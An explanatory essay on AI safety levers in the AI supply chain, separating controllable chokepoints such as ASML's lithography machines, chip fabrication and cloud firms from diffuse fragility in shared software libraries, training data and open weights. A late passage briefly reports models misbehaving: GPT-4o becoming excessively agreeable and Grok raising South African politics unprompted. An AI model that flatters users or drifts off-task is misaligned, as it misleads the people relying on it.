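# Which AI safety measures rest on controllable bottlenecks and which on shared fragility

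## How AI is built and where safety measures take hold

AI safety measures are meant to lower the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, for example when it helps people plan cyberattacks or build weapons, or when systems operate outside anyone's control. Developers can apply some of these measures to their own products, but many proposals are aimed at systems that other people make or use. Those proposals need a safety lever, which is a point in the production process where somebody can intervene.

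Some AI safety measures depend on a single company. One Dutch firm makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the government that licenses its exports can influence who makes those chips. Other measures involve things that nearly everyone uses and nobody can shut off, such as free software libraries or text from the public web.

### Training, inference and weights

The most capable current AI models, called frontier models, are general-purpose systems that can write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. Each is a neural network, a very large number of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a program sets the weights automatically. It runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights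 slightly to reduce the error. The finished model's abilities are stored in these weights, which are kept as a computer file, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

Training has two main phases. The first, pre-training, gives the model a broad base of information. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In the second phase, developers refine this base model, largely through fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images or reward it for answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning takes much less processing power than pre-training, so people who could never have built the model themselves can still fine-tune it if they can get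 the weights.

Inference is the running of a model after training, which happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point). Inference now needs more compute because recent models work through long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Limiting someone's supply of chips can therefore restrict how much they use a model as well as what they can train.

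### From the lithography machine to the finished model

A chip begins as a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine sends light through a patterned mask, shrinks the image and projects it onto the disc. The factory then etches the pattern and starts on the next layer. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch company's annual report for 2025, puts the whole process at up to six months and hundreds of steps. Finer patterns need light of shorter wavelength, so the newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), uses a longer wavelength and keeps a thin layer of water between lens and disc to sharpen the image. ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. It buys its lenses and mirrors from a sole supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, and could not stay in business without them. The safety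 measure at this stage is the export licence, which ASML must obtain for every EUV machine and some immersion DUV machines.

The next suppliers are the firms that design and make AI chips. Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, lead in design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks the industry, shows how few manufacturers they depend on. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and TSMC joins the two. Export controls also apply at this stage. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American rules effectively closed that market. Another proposal would track AI chips from manufacture onward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*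 (2025) argues that this would be comparatively easy because fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make them. However, China has its own chip designer, Huawei, which recently overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute.

The chips then go into data centres, mostly American ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. From the same data, Epoch AI calculated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad. All five American companies except Meta are major cloud providers, which rent out part of their capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, rent almost all their compute from cloud providers.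 OpenAI uses mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic uses Google and Amazon. A know-your-customer rule would suit this stage, requiring cloud companies to identify who is renting their machines and to report some of those customers.

AI also depends on software, which comes from many more suppliers than compute does. Developers commonly train models with PyTorch, a free library, and serve them to users with others such as vLLM. Each library relies on further libraries. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced everything needed to run a reference set of 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. One safety measure at this stage is the signed attestation, a tamper-evident record of who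 built a package and how, which lets a user check that a download is genuine.

Training data comes from even more sources. A frontier data set contains an immense number of examples from across the internet, mostly written by people who had no dealings with the developer. The closest thing to a supplier is an organisation that crawls the web and passes on the results. The developer's main opportunity to apply safety measures to the data is during curation, before training starts. Besides removing duplicates and private information, a team can filter out material that contains dangerous knowledge, so that the model has less of it to learn.

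The last step in the chain is deciding who gets the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests to those servers. This lets the developer filter inputs and outputs and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually through Hugging Face, the main site for distributing such models. Open weights help researchers and poorer organisations a good deal. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall them after release, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them where no one is monitoring. The obvious safety measure for these models is to test them before release and withhold the dangerous ones.

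The number of suppliers rises steeply along this chain, as Akimitsu (2026) shows in *Artificial Intelligence* by applying a standard measure of market concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, to each stage. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. EUV machines score 10,000, equivalent to one firm. Advanced chip packaging, where TSMC has 90% of the market, scores 8,100, or about 1.2 firms, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, or 2.4. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, or seven firms, and the use of frontier models scores about 1,150, or almost nine.

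Those last two scores are rough because cloud revenue stands in for installed computing capacity, and the figure for models comes from a single service that passes users' requests on to many providers. Akimitsu gives no score for software libraries or training data, where a count of firms would not mean much. A low count does not by itself give anyone control, and it is often unclear who depends on whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the links between organisations as poorly documented.

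### A refused licence and a faulty library

Since 2019 the Dutch government, under US pressure, has not allowed any EUV machine to be exported to China. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised with ASML's executives the suspicion that one might be operating there anyway. ASML denied it, and nobody has made evidence public. The company argues that it would be close to impossible to move a machine unnoticed, let alone run it, because each one is about the size of a school bus, weighs some 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds only small numbers of them. ASML has an interest in saying so, but its argument also explains why an export ban can work in practice.

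The Dutch government could act on one company without consent from China or the Chinese chipmakers that wanted the machine. The United States also has influence, through diplomacy and its own export rules, and the two governments sometimes disagree. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that in November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over an American bill that would impose sweeping restrictions on ASML's business in China. EUV machines were already barred, so the dispute is over ASML's other sales in China, which accounted for 29% of its revenue in 2025. Extending a restriction can therefore take two governments, even when only one firm makes the product.

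LiteLLM is a free, open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Early in 2026, attackers compromised a component of the automated system that builds and publishes its releases. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, this let the attackers publish a version with a hidden back door that stole passwords and digital keys to firms' cloud accounts and servers.

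Many people were able to act here, but each could do only a little. A library's maintainers can publish a clean version, and the site that distributes it can remove the compromised one, but neither step cleans computers that have already installed the compromised version. Every affected firm has to discover that it uses the library, which may have been installed without its knowledge as a dependency of other software, and then update it and replace any stolen keys. No government or company can do this for all the affected firms, and no complete list of them exists.

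Restricting access to the library, as one might restrict a supply of machines, would not help either, because its users are the people who need protection. But anyone can start making it safer. A maintainer can fix a bug without a treaty, and each firm that installs the fix is safer whether or not the others do. The difficulty is that so much can depend on people with so few resources. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on these dependencies, Cen (2025) illustrates this with a well-known cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on one small project that somebody in Nebraska has maintained, without thanks, since 2003.

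The same two questions, who could act and on whom, apply to each of the measures along the chain.

| Stage | Safety measure | Who would have to act | On whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Refuse an export licence | The Dutch government | One firm |
| AI chips | Track chips from manufacture | Governments of the countries with the plants | Fewer than 20 plants |
| Cloud | Identify customers | Governments with authority over the large cloud firms | Several large firms and many small ones |
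| Software libraries | Sign releases and repair faults | Maintainers of thousands of packages | Every firm that installs them |
| Training data | Filter out dangerous material | Each developer separately | Its own data set |
| Closed-weight models | Filter requests and answers | Each developer separately | Its own customers |
| Open-weight models | Withhold dangerous models | Every developer able to build a comparable one | Their own releases |

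Any developer can filter dangerous knowledge out of its own training data without asking anyone. But the unfiltered web pages remain available, and a rival that trains on them gets a model with that knowledge intact. Withholding weights has a more serious version of the same weakness, because a single release by anyone makes the capability permanently available to everyone. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American organisations released 68. A policy of keeping dangerous weights private would have to bind developers in at least these two countries, and no agreement between the two countries does that.

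An assessment of any AI safety measure should establish whether an existing actor can carry it out or whether it depends on an agreement that nobody has made. Proposals seldom spell this out. A plan to restrict chipmaking machines and a plan to keep dangerous models off the internet can look alike on paper, since each is a rule about what may be passed on to whom. But an official in The Hague already has the power to refuse in the first case, while the second plan works only if many developers and at least two rival governments all refuse together.

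## What makes a bottleneck controllable

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that users cannot bypass soon and that an identifiable actor can deliberately close or meter (limit how much goes through, or to whom). Many writers use the word more broadly. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, applies it to any concentrated point of passage where a disruption would have effects far beyond the place itself. The Panama Canal qualifies partly because of drought, which lowered its reservoirs in 2023 and 2024 and forced the authorities to limit the number of ships. But a drought delays ships regardless of who owns them, while a safety measure needs someone who can decide who gets access.

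### Hubs, jurisdiction and institutions

The political scientists Farrell and Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how governments come to hold this kind of power. Their argument starts with networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. As a network grows, a few nodes usually collect far more ties than the rest and become hubs. This happens because newcomers prefer to connect to well-connected nodes, many services become more useful as more people join, and traffic costs less to handle in one place. Leaving an established hub is hard because a competitor has to persuade many users to move together. Businesses build hubs to save money or gain market power, usually without considering foreign policy.

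A government can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it. Most hubs are in rich industrial countries, especially the United States, so Farrell and Newman expect only the United States, the European Union and increasingly China to benefit much. If the hubs are in several jurisdictions, their governments may have to act together.

The government also needs domestic laws that let it give orders to the hub and an agency that can enforce them. If it has these as well as jurisdiction, it can collect information from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Bentham's design for a building where a few people can observe everyone else. It can also cut users off or penalise them for using the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. Both go further than an ordinary trade ban, which stops only the country's own trade with the target and lets the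 target look for other partners. A government that controls a hub can interrupt dealings between two foreign countries.

### Bank messages and internet traffic

Farrell and Newman's first case is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly so they would not depend on a system that a New York competitor was developing. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid taking sides between New York and London. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

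In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it merely carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena SWIFT's data. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a duplicate set of records in Virginia, and for years it secretly gave the Treasury information for tracing terrorist finance.

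Cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT took action by both the United States and the EU. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted wording that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited such services to the banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected those banks, including Iran's central bank, and getting the measure lifted became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations. Farrell and Newman think it unlikely that the EU would have acted without American pressure, because its decision-making was so fragmented. The United States might also have struggled against united European opposition. On this account SWIFT was a coordinated chokepoint, one that closes only if several independent holders act together.

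Later events fit this account less well. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to restore the restrictions, and this time the EU resisted. SWIFT still cut off important Iranian banks, though it said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The American threat seems to have been enough. Agreement between the United States and the EU made the cut-off easier in 2012, but a single government may be able to force one alone if it can threaten the intermediary with something worse than losing a few customers.

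The internet is the second case. Its designers gave it many possible routes between any two points, so a government that blocked one would achieve little. But hubs still formed. About 300 cables came to carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a few American companies came to dominate online services. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia.

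The United States made full use of this position for surveillance. The PRISM programme gave it authority to make technology companies hand over records about foreigners. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, also collected data in bulk through telecommunications firms such as AT&T. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said, "This is a home game for us." The United States did not need its allies' consent, and some of them formally objected.

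But the United States did not use these hubs to shut other countries out. It had chosen to let internet businesses regulate themselves, so it had few legal means of ordering them to exclude anyone. It also had little wish to, because successive administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies. They could not credibly tell other governments to leave the internet alone while interfering with it themselves. In 2016 the United States gave up its implicit veto over ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names.

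Concentration alone does not give control. The hubs were on American soil, but the government still could not use them as it used SWIFT. It lacked both the legal tools and the desire to have them, so it is hard to say which mattered more. A government that badly wants a power can often legislate for it, as the United States did with surveillance after 2001. Both cases also centre on one unusually powerful country, and Farrell and Newman present them only as a check on whether their argument is plausible.

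### What makes computing power easier to govern

Even a government with full authority over a hub may fail to control the product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make compute a better target for regulation than the other inputs to AI.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of tens of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes, and the data centre around it can cover several football fields. It is also excludable, because whoever has the chips can cut off other people's access, and computing time that one customer uses is not available to another. A published data set or algorithm has neither feature. Anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access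 to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Compute is quantifiable as well, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply is concentrated in a few firms, and newcomers cannot quickly add to it. Sastry and colleagues rate the main inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
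| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the column for trained models shows why market shares alone are not enough to judge whether a bottleneck is controllable. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, so the supply of models is as concentrated as that of compute. Models are still harder to control than compute, because their weights are easy to copy and the copies are hard to find.

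Detection has limits even for compute. Satellite images reveal most large data centres, but some could be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Outsiders also can't tell which model a data centre is training or running. A government would need the owner to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises questions about privacy and how much of a regulator's work private companies will do.

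### Enlisting private companies

Lawyers have a theory of what makes a bottleneck controllable. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold private parties liable for others' misconduct that they could have disrupted by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to approve a dishonest client's books and a bank that turns away a money launderer are both gatekeepers.

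Kraakman set four conditions for imposing a legal duty on gatekeepers to prevent misconduct, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applied them to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoers must fail to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must have too little reason of their own to prevent it, since otherwise no new duty is necessary. Third, gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or where else they could take their business. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect it at a reasonable cost.

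Competition makes reliable gatekeeping difficult. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation on the economics of law enforcement, points out that wrongdoers can shop for the least careful gatekeeper. Each bank then has a reason to be stricter than other banks, so that money launderers go elsewhere. Some banks have gone further and left Caribbean countries, which can deprive honest people of banking too. Kraakman included such harm to innocent third parties when judging whether a gatekeeper's duty was worthwhile.

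Gatekeepers can also disappear. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, in a copyright infringement case. Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of such software. The newest file-sharing systems connected users directly, often with no central website or service that a court could shut down.

### A checklist and two test cases

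Taken together, the work on hubs, compute and gatekeepers suggests five conditions that a bottleneck must meet before a particular government can use it as a chokepoint:

1. No quick substitute. Users would need longer to replace the product than the measure needs to do its job.
2. An identifiable holder. Some firm or agency can refuse a particular customer and make the refusal stick.
3. Legal reach. The government has jurisdiction over the holder, and the laws and officials to enforce an order.
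4. The will to use it. The government will accept the commercial and diplomatic costs, and so will any other government whose help it needs.
5. Visible evasion. Inspectors can notice smuggling, false names or unusual purchases in time to respond.

A bottleneck that fails any one of these conditions does not give the government a reliable way to stop anyone, though it may still matter a good deal to the people who depend on it.

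Suppose a firm sells 90% of the world's supply of some component because it is the cheapest, but competitors could replace its output within a year. TSMC has the same share of advanced chip packaging but would be much harder to replace. The component market would still score at least as high on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is calculated from market shares alone and doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier.

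*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, scores a country's exposure from 1 to 5 on several separate scales, including market concentration and replacement time, with 5 the most exposed. A market that one or two firms control gets a 4 for concentration. A product that takes six to twelve months to replace gets only a 3 for replacement time, while a 5 means that replacement would take many years or might never work.

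A refusal by the cheap firm would therefore cause a delay of at most a year, and its customers would move to competitors. A year might be enough for a short-term measure, such as holding back a product while engineers repair a known fault, but not for keeping a technology from a hostile state for a decade. The firm could impose a mild condition for longer. If it undercuts its competitors by 20% and a duty to identify customers adds 5% to its price, most customers will stay. But those with something to hide, whom the duty is meant to catch, will be the most willing to pay more elsewhere. Kraakman's condition about wrongdoers' alternatives addresses this problem.

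If an irreplaceable firm's factories, staff and owners are all abroad, a regulator cannot give it orders, even when the regulator knows exactly that this firm holds the bottleneck. The regulator's country depends on the monopoly, while the firm's home government may be able to use it as a chokepoint. A list of controllable bottlenecks is therefore incomplete unless it includes who would control each one.

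The regulator could try to extend its reach by persuading the firm's home government to act, as the United States has done with the Netherlands over ASML's machines. It could also threaten to cut the firm off from something it needs, such as customers, parts or access to banks, as the United States did with SWIFT in 2018. Both methods favour large countries, because a small one may have nothing to bargain with, even if its safety rule is good.

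### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

Critics of such measures object that every use encourages other countries to build around the chokepoint. There is some historical evidence for this. Before the First World War, when Britain had a near monopoly on international communications, Germany tried to develop wireless in response to British control of undersea telegraph cables. In 2014, after Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman report that an American decision to exclude the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from global supply chains apparently led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

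Natural gas provides stronger evidence than the reactions to SWIFT, which in 2019 were largely speeches and plans. Russia once supplied about 40% of the EU's gas imports, much of it through pipelines that Europe could not quickly replace. When Russia sharply cut its exports after invading Ukraine, Wood writes, Europe had to diversify rapidly and at great cost, buying more liquefied gas by sea and investing faster in renewable energy. But other countries already sold gas. Switching is harder when nobody else makes the product, and Sastry and colleagues note that EUV lithography machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

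Evasion of chip restrictions is likely to come in stages. At first, buyers smuggle chips, rent them abroad or use types that the rules don't cover. Later, they make do with larger numbers of weaker chips, and their government has more reason to finance a separate supply chain. If that supply chain succeeds, the restricting country loses its power to withhold chips and much of its ability to see what the other country is doing.

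Supporters of restrictions can accept all this and answer that they wanted to gain time. A ban might, for example, spur users to develop a substitute in eight years instead of 15. It would deny them the product for those eight years, but governments would lose a chokepoint that, if left unused, would have lasted another seven. The ban is worthwhile if the greatest danger falls in the first eight years, or if governments use them to build defences that last, but not if the danger comes in year ten. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the argument often depends on how soon people expect dangerous AI systems and how hard they think the product is to copy.

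Sim and colleagues advise countries that hold a chokepoint to preserve it within an alliance and use it as a deterrent, "not a routinely deployed weapon". This suits a government that hopes to discourage others from cutting it off, since it can make that threat only while the chokepoint lasts. It suits a safety measure less well if the aim is to delay a dangerous technology, because a chokepoint causes delay only when it is used. Restraint doesn't fully protect a chokepoint either. Farrell and Newman expect states to look for alternatives if they merely fear being targeted. They see the greatest risk to American power in a loss of trust among allies, since European governments have authority over some of the hubs and are better placed than most to create new ones.

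### Countries that hold no chokepoint

Most governments face these questions as users of technology that others control, and the framework by Sim and colleagues is mainly for them. It covers how exposed a country is to losing a technology, how much the loss would matter, and whether the country could realistically do anything about it. Sim and colleagues keep the last question separate because governments tend to assume that if a technology is vital, they can secure it.

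Sim and colleagues use Britain's dependence on cloud computing as their example of a risk that a country has to live with. Amazon and Microsoft take 70 to 80% of the revenue in the British market, and fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year. A domestic competitor, UKCloud, collapsed. Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand, so it cannot dictate terms as a customer. Sim and colleagues recommend that Britain make switching easier where it can and give special protection to its most sensitive systems, without trying to build a national equivalent.

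Singapore has more options with AI models. It cannot afford to train frontier models from scratch, but its companies can use software that lets them switch easily between suppliers' models. It can also adapt open-weight models. Its SEA-LION project has done so for South-East Asian languages, starting from the Chinese model Qwen and the American model Llama.

Open-weight models appeal to a country like Singapore because nobody can recall them. Dangerous open-weight models are a safety problem for the same reason. Singapore could fully agree with the purpose of a safety measure and still have good reason to oppose it if it worked by giving Washington or Beijing the power to cut off Singapore's access to AI.

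## What makes a shared dependency fragile

A shared dependency is a component that many systems use, whether or not anyone controls it. Diffuse fragility occurs when many systems are exposed to the same fault through a shared dependency that no single actor can control access to. The compromised LiteLLM release exposed firms in this way. A safety measure rests on diffuse fragility when it works by repairing or changing the dependency, for example by signing releases so that users can spot a fake.

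Several other conditions look similar:

| Condition | Does one fault hit many users? | Can one actor gate the component? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unreliability | No | Makes no difference | Each firm's own server breaks down now and then |
| Market concentration | Sometimes | Sometimes | One firm makes most of the world's hard disks |
| Single point of failure with an owner | Yes | Yes | A large cloud provider has an outage |
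| Diffuse fragility | Yes | No | A flaw sits in a free library that thousands of products contain |

Market concentration is easy to confuse with fragility, but either can exist without the other. One firm might make 90% of all hard disks, but the disks wear out at different times, so each failure affects only one owner. Hundreds of competing companies can build the same free software library into their products, so one flaw could affect them all. Market share figures wouldn't show this shared dependency.

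### Ten firms and one component

Suppose ten firms each run a service that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten services fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. That would happen on average once in about 20 million times the age of the universe. If every failure instead comes from one component that all ten firms use, the services all fail together on 1% of days, or three to four times a year.

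| | Independent failures | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance of that number | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10^-20 | 1% |

If a shared component fails as often as separate ones would, the average number of failures and each firm's own record are the same either way, so neither reveals the danger. Sharing even leaves more days with no failures, because the failures happen together. Sharing is worse when simultaneous failures do more harm than the same failures spread out. Ten shops that each lose a day's sales lose the same total either way, but ten hospitals that take in one another's patients can cope with one closure at a time, not ten at once.

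Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully shared failures. If ten firms each fail on 1% of days, and a shared component causes a tenth of each firm's failures, all ten fail together on at least 0.1% of days. That is about once in three years, or 10^17 times as often as if their failures were independent. Anyone estimating the risk of a simultaneous failure therefore has to find out which components the firms share, and firms often don't know this about their own software.

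### Networks with hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) studied how a network's shape affects its response to faults. They compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were random, so most nodes had about the same number. In the other, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produces hubs in the way that Farrell and Newman describe. They then removed nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between the remaining nodes.

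Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not lengthen paths in the network with hubs. Most of its nodes have few links, so a random choice nearly always lands on one that hardly matters. Removing the best-connected 5% instead doubled the average path length, and removing the best-connected 18% or so broke the network into isolated pieces. In the network without hubs, random and targeted removal had similar effects.

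A map of 6,209 of the networks that made up the internet showed the same pattern. Losing 2.5% of them at random had no effect on path length, while losing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. This helps explain why the internet keeps working even though routers often break down, and why a deliberate attack could do much more damage.

The result applies only partly to AI. On the internet, a message can usually take another route around a missing node. A chipmaker needs all of its main inputs, so it has no such alternative if it cannot get an EUV machine. A supplier with only a handful of customers can therefore stop production across an industry, even though it has too few connections to count as a hub. The reassuring half of the result is also weaker for software, because a bug in a popular library reaches everyone who installs that version, even if the bug was introduced by accident.

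### Software monoculture

Security specialists call a computing environment a monoculture when most of its machines run the same software. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of genetically identical plants. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the comparison to Microsoft, whose Windows system made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its publisher, a trade association, had warned of software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft. The association said that it and the seven specialists who wrote the report had reached their conclusions independently.

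The argument depends on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A second, identical computer helps if the first one breaks down, but not against a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, because the worm can infect both. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because many computers ran the same vulnerable software.

Slammer also showed that a central fix may achieve little. Microsoft had published one six months earlier, but many ordinary users did not know how to install fixes, and operators of critical systems feared that installing one would break something else.

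Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that competitors needed to make compatible products. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into one company for Windows and another for applications, because customers would then have two monopolies.

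Schneier (2010), one of the seven, later pointed out weaknesses in the case in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He noted that the Storm worm infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims, and that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Running two systems also takes more expertise, and experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can manage two. Two operating systems give little of the protection that potato farmers get from growing hundreds of varieties. Bradner (2004) had also seen too few systems as a problem. With ten operating systems that shared no code, a flaw in one would threaten about 10% of an organisation's machines, but he thought it almost impossible to find more than three.

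Schneier adds that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. How much this matters depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause the harm. In the example of the ten firms, at least one firm has a failure on 9.6% of days with separate components, and on 1% with a shared one. A company guarding a secret, such as the weights of an unreleased model, loses it at the first break-in, so it may do best with one very well-defended system. A health service that has to keep some hospitals open has more reason to want variety.

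Better maintenance makes a shared component fail less often, but each failure still affects every firm. If the ten firms pool their money and cut the component's daily failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of firm failures falls from 0.1 to 0.01 a day. All ten still fail together on one day in a thousand.

The US Air Force consulted a workshop of experts when it decided to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2008) summarised their advice in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. The experts recommended going ahead because they believed that most weaknesses came from badly configured machines and that specialists could get one standard configuration right. But they had no data on how common such weaknesses were, and they expected attackers to respond by looking for design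 flaws in the shared software.

One way to reduce the risk is to vary the machines automatically. A program can store its data at different, randomly chosen places in memory on each computer, so an attack written for one layout will probably fail on another. This keeps the advantages of a single product, and *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called combining a single product with automatic variation a sensible defence. However, it doesn't always work, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is a poor outcome for a system that has to keep running.

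### When a shared algorithm works as intended

A monoculture can do harm even if nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which both firms rationally use the algorithm even though both would do better if neither did.

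An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Only one of three candidates is good. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two names, and one of them gets the best candidate 85% of the time. If each firm uses its own human evaluator instead, the firm that chooses first hires her 60% of the time. When it misses her, the other firm, working from a separate list, still hires her 70% of the time. Together they hire her 88% of the time, so the second opinion more than makes up for the algorithm's greater accuracy.

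Neither firm has a reason to provide that second opinion, because the algorithm gives it a better chance of hiring her whichever method its rival uses. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm's chance is 42.5% with the algorithm and 40.5% with a human evaluator. If the rival uses a human evaluator, the chances are 50.5% and 44%. The best arrangement, with one firm using each method, would find her 91% of the time, but the firm with the human evaluator would want to switch.

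Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, an arrangement in which no firm wants to change its choice is at least half as good as the best possible one. They call this reassuring, though losing half the value would still be serious. The proof also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Critics of monoculture fear bias in an algorithm that everyone uses. The guarantee weakens if a source is systematically biased, and it disappears if there is no restriction on the bias.

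Buying AI models from several companies may provide fewer independent opinions than it seems to. In *AI in Government* (2025), the pseudonymous writer prue warns that leading models have similar designs, learn from overlapping web data and go through similar training, so they might all misread the same diplomatic signal. This is plausible, but prue's examples of misbehaviour do little to support it because each affected only one company's model. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable, and xAI's Grok brought up South African politics unprompted. To find out how much protection a second model gives, a buyer would have to measure how often the two make the same mistakes.

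### What a map of AI companies measures

If networks are vulnerable at their hubs, a map of the AI industry should help find those hubs. Cen and colleagues have built the largest public map. They began with 36 developers of large models and ran automated Google searches on each for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between pairs of organisations, such as investments, sales and partnerships, from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents.

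The researchers merged different names for the same organisation, dropped those that appeared fewer than three times, and counted each type of tie between two organisations at most once per month. This left 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties. They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full, found one error and could not verify the other four.

For the ties between companies, they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index without multiplying it by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 1:

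| Ties between companies | Number of companies | Share of the top tenth | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 86% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 0.036 | 28 |
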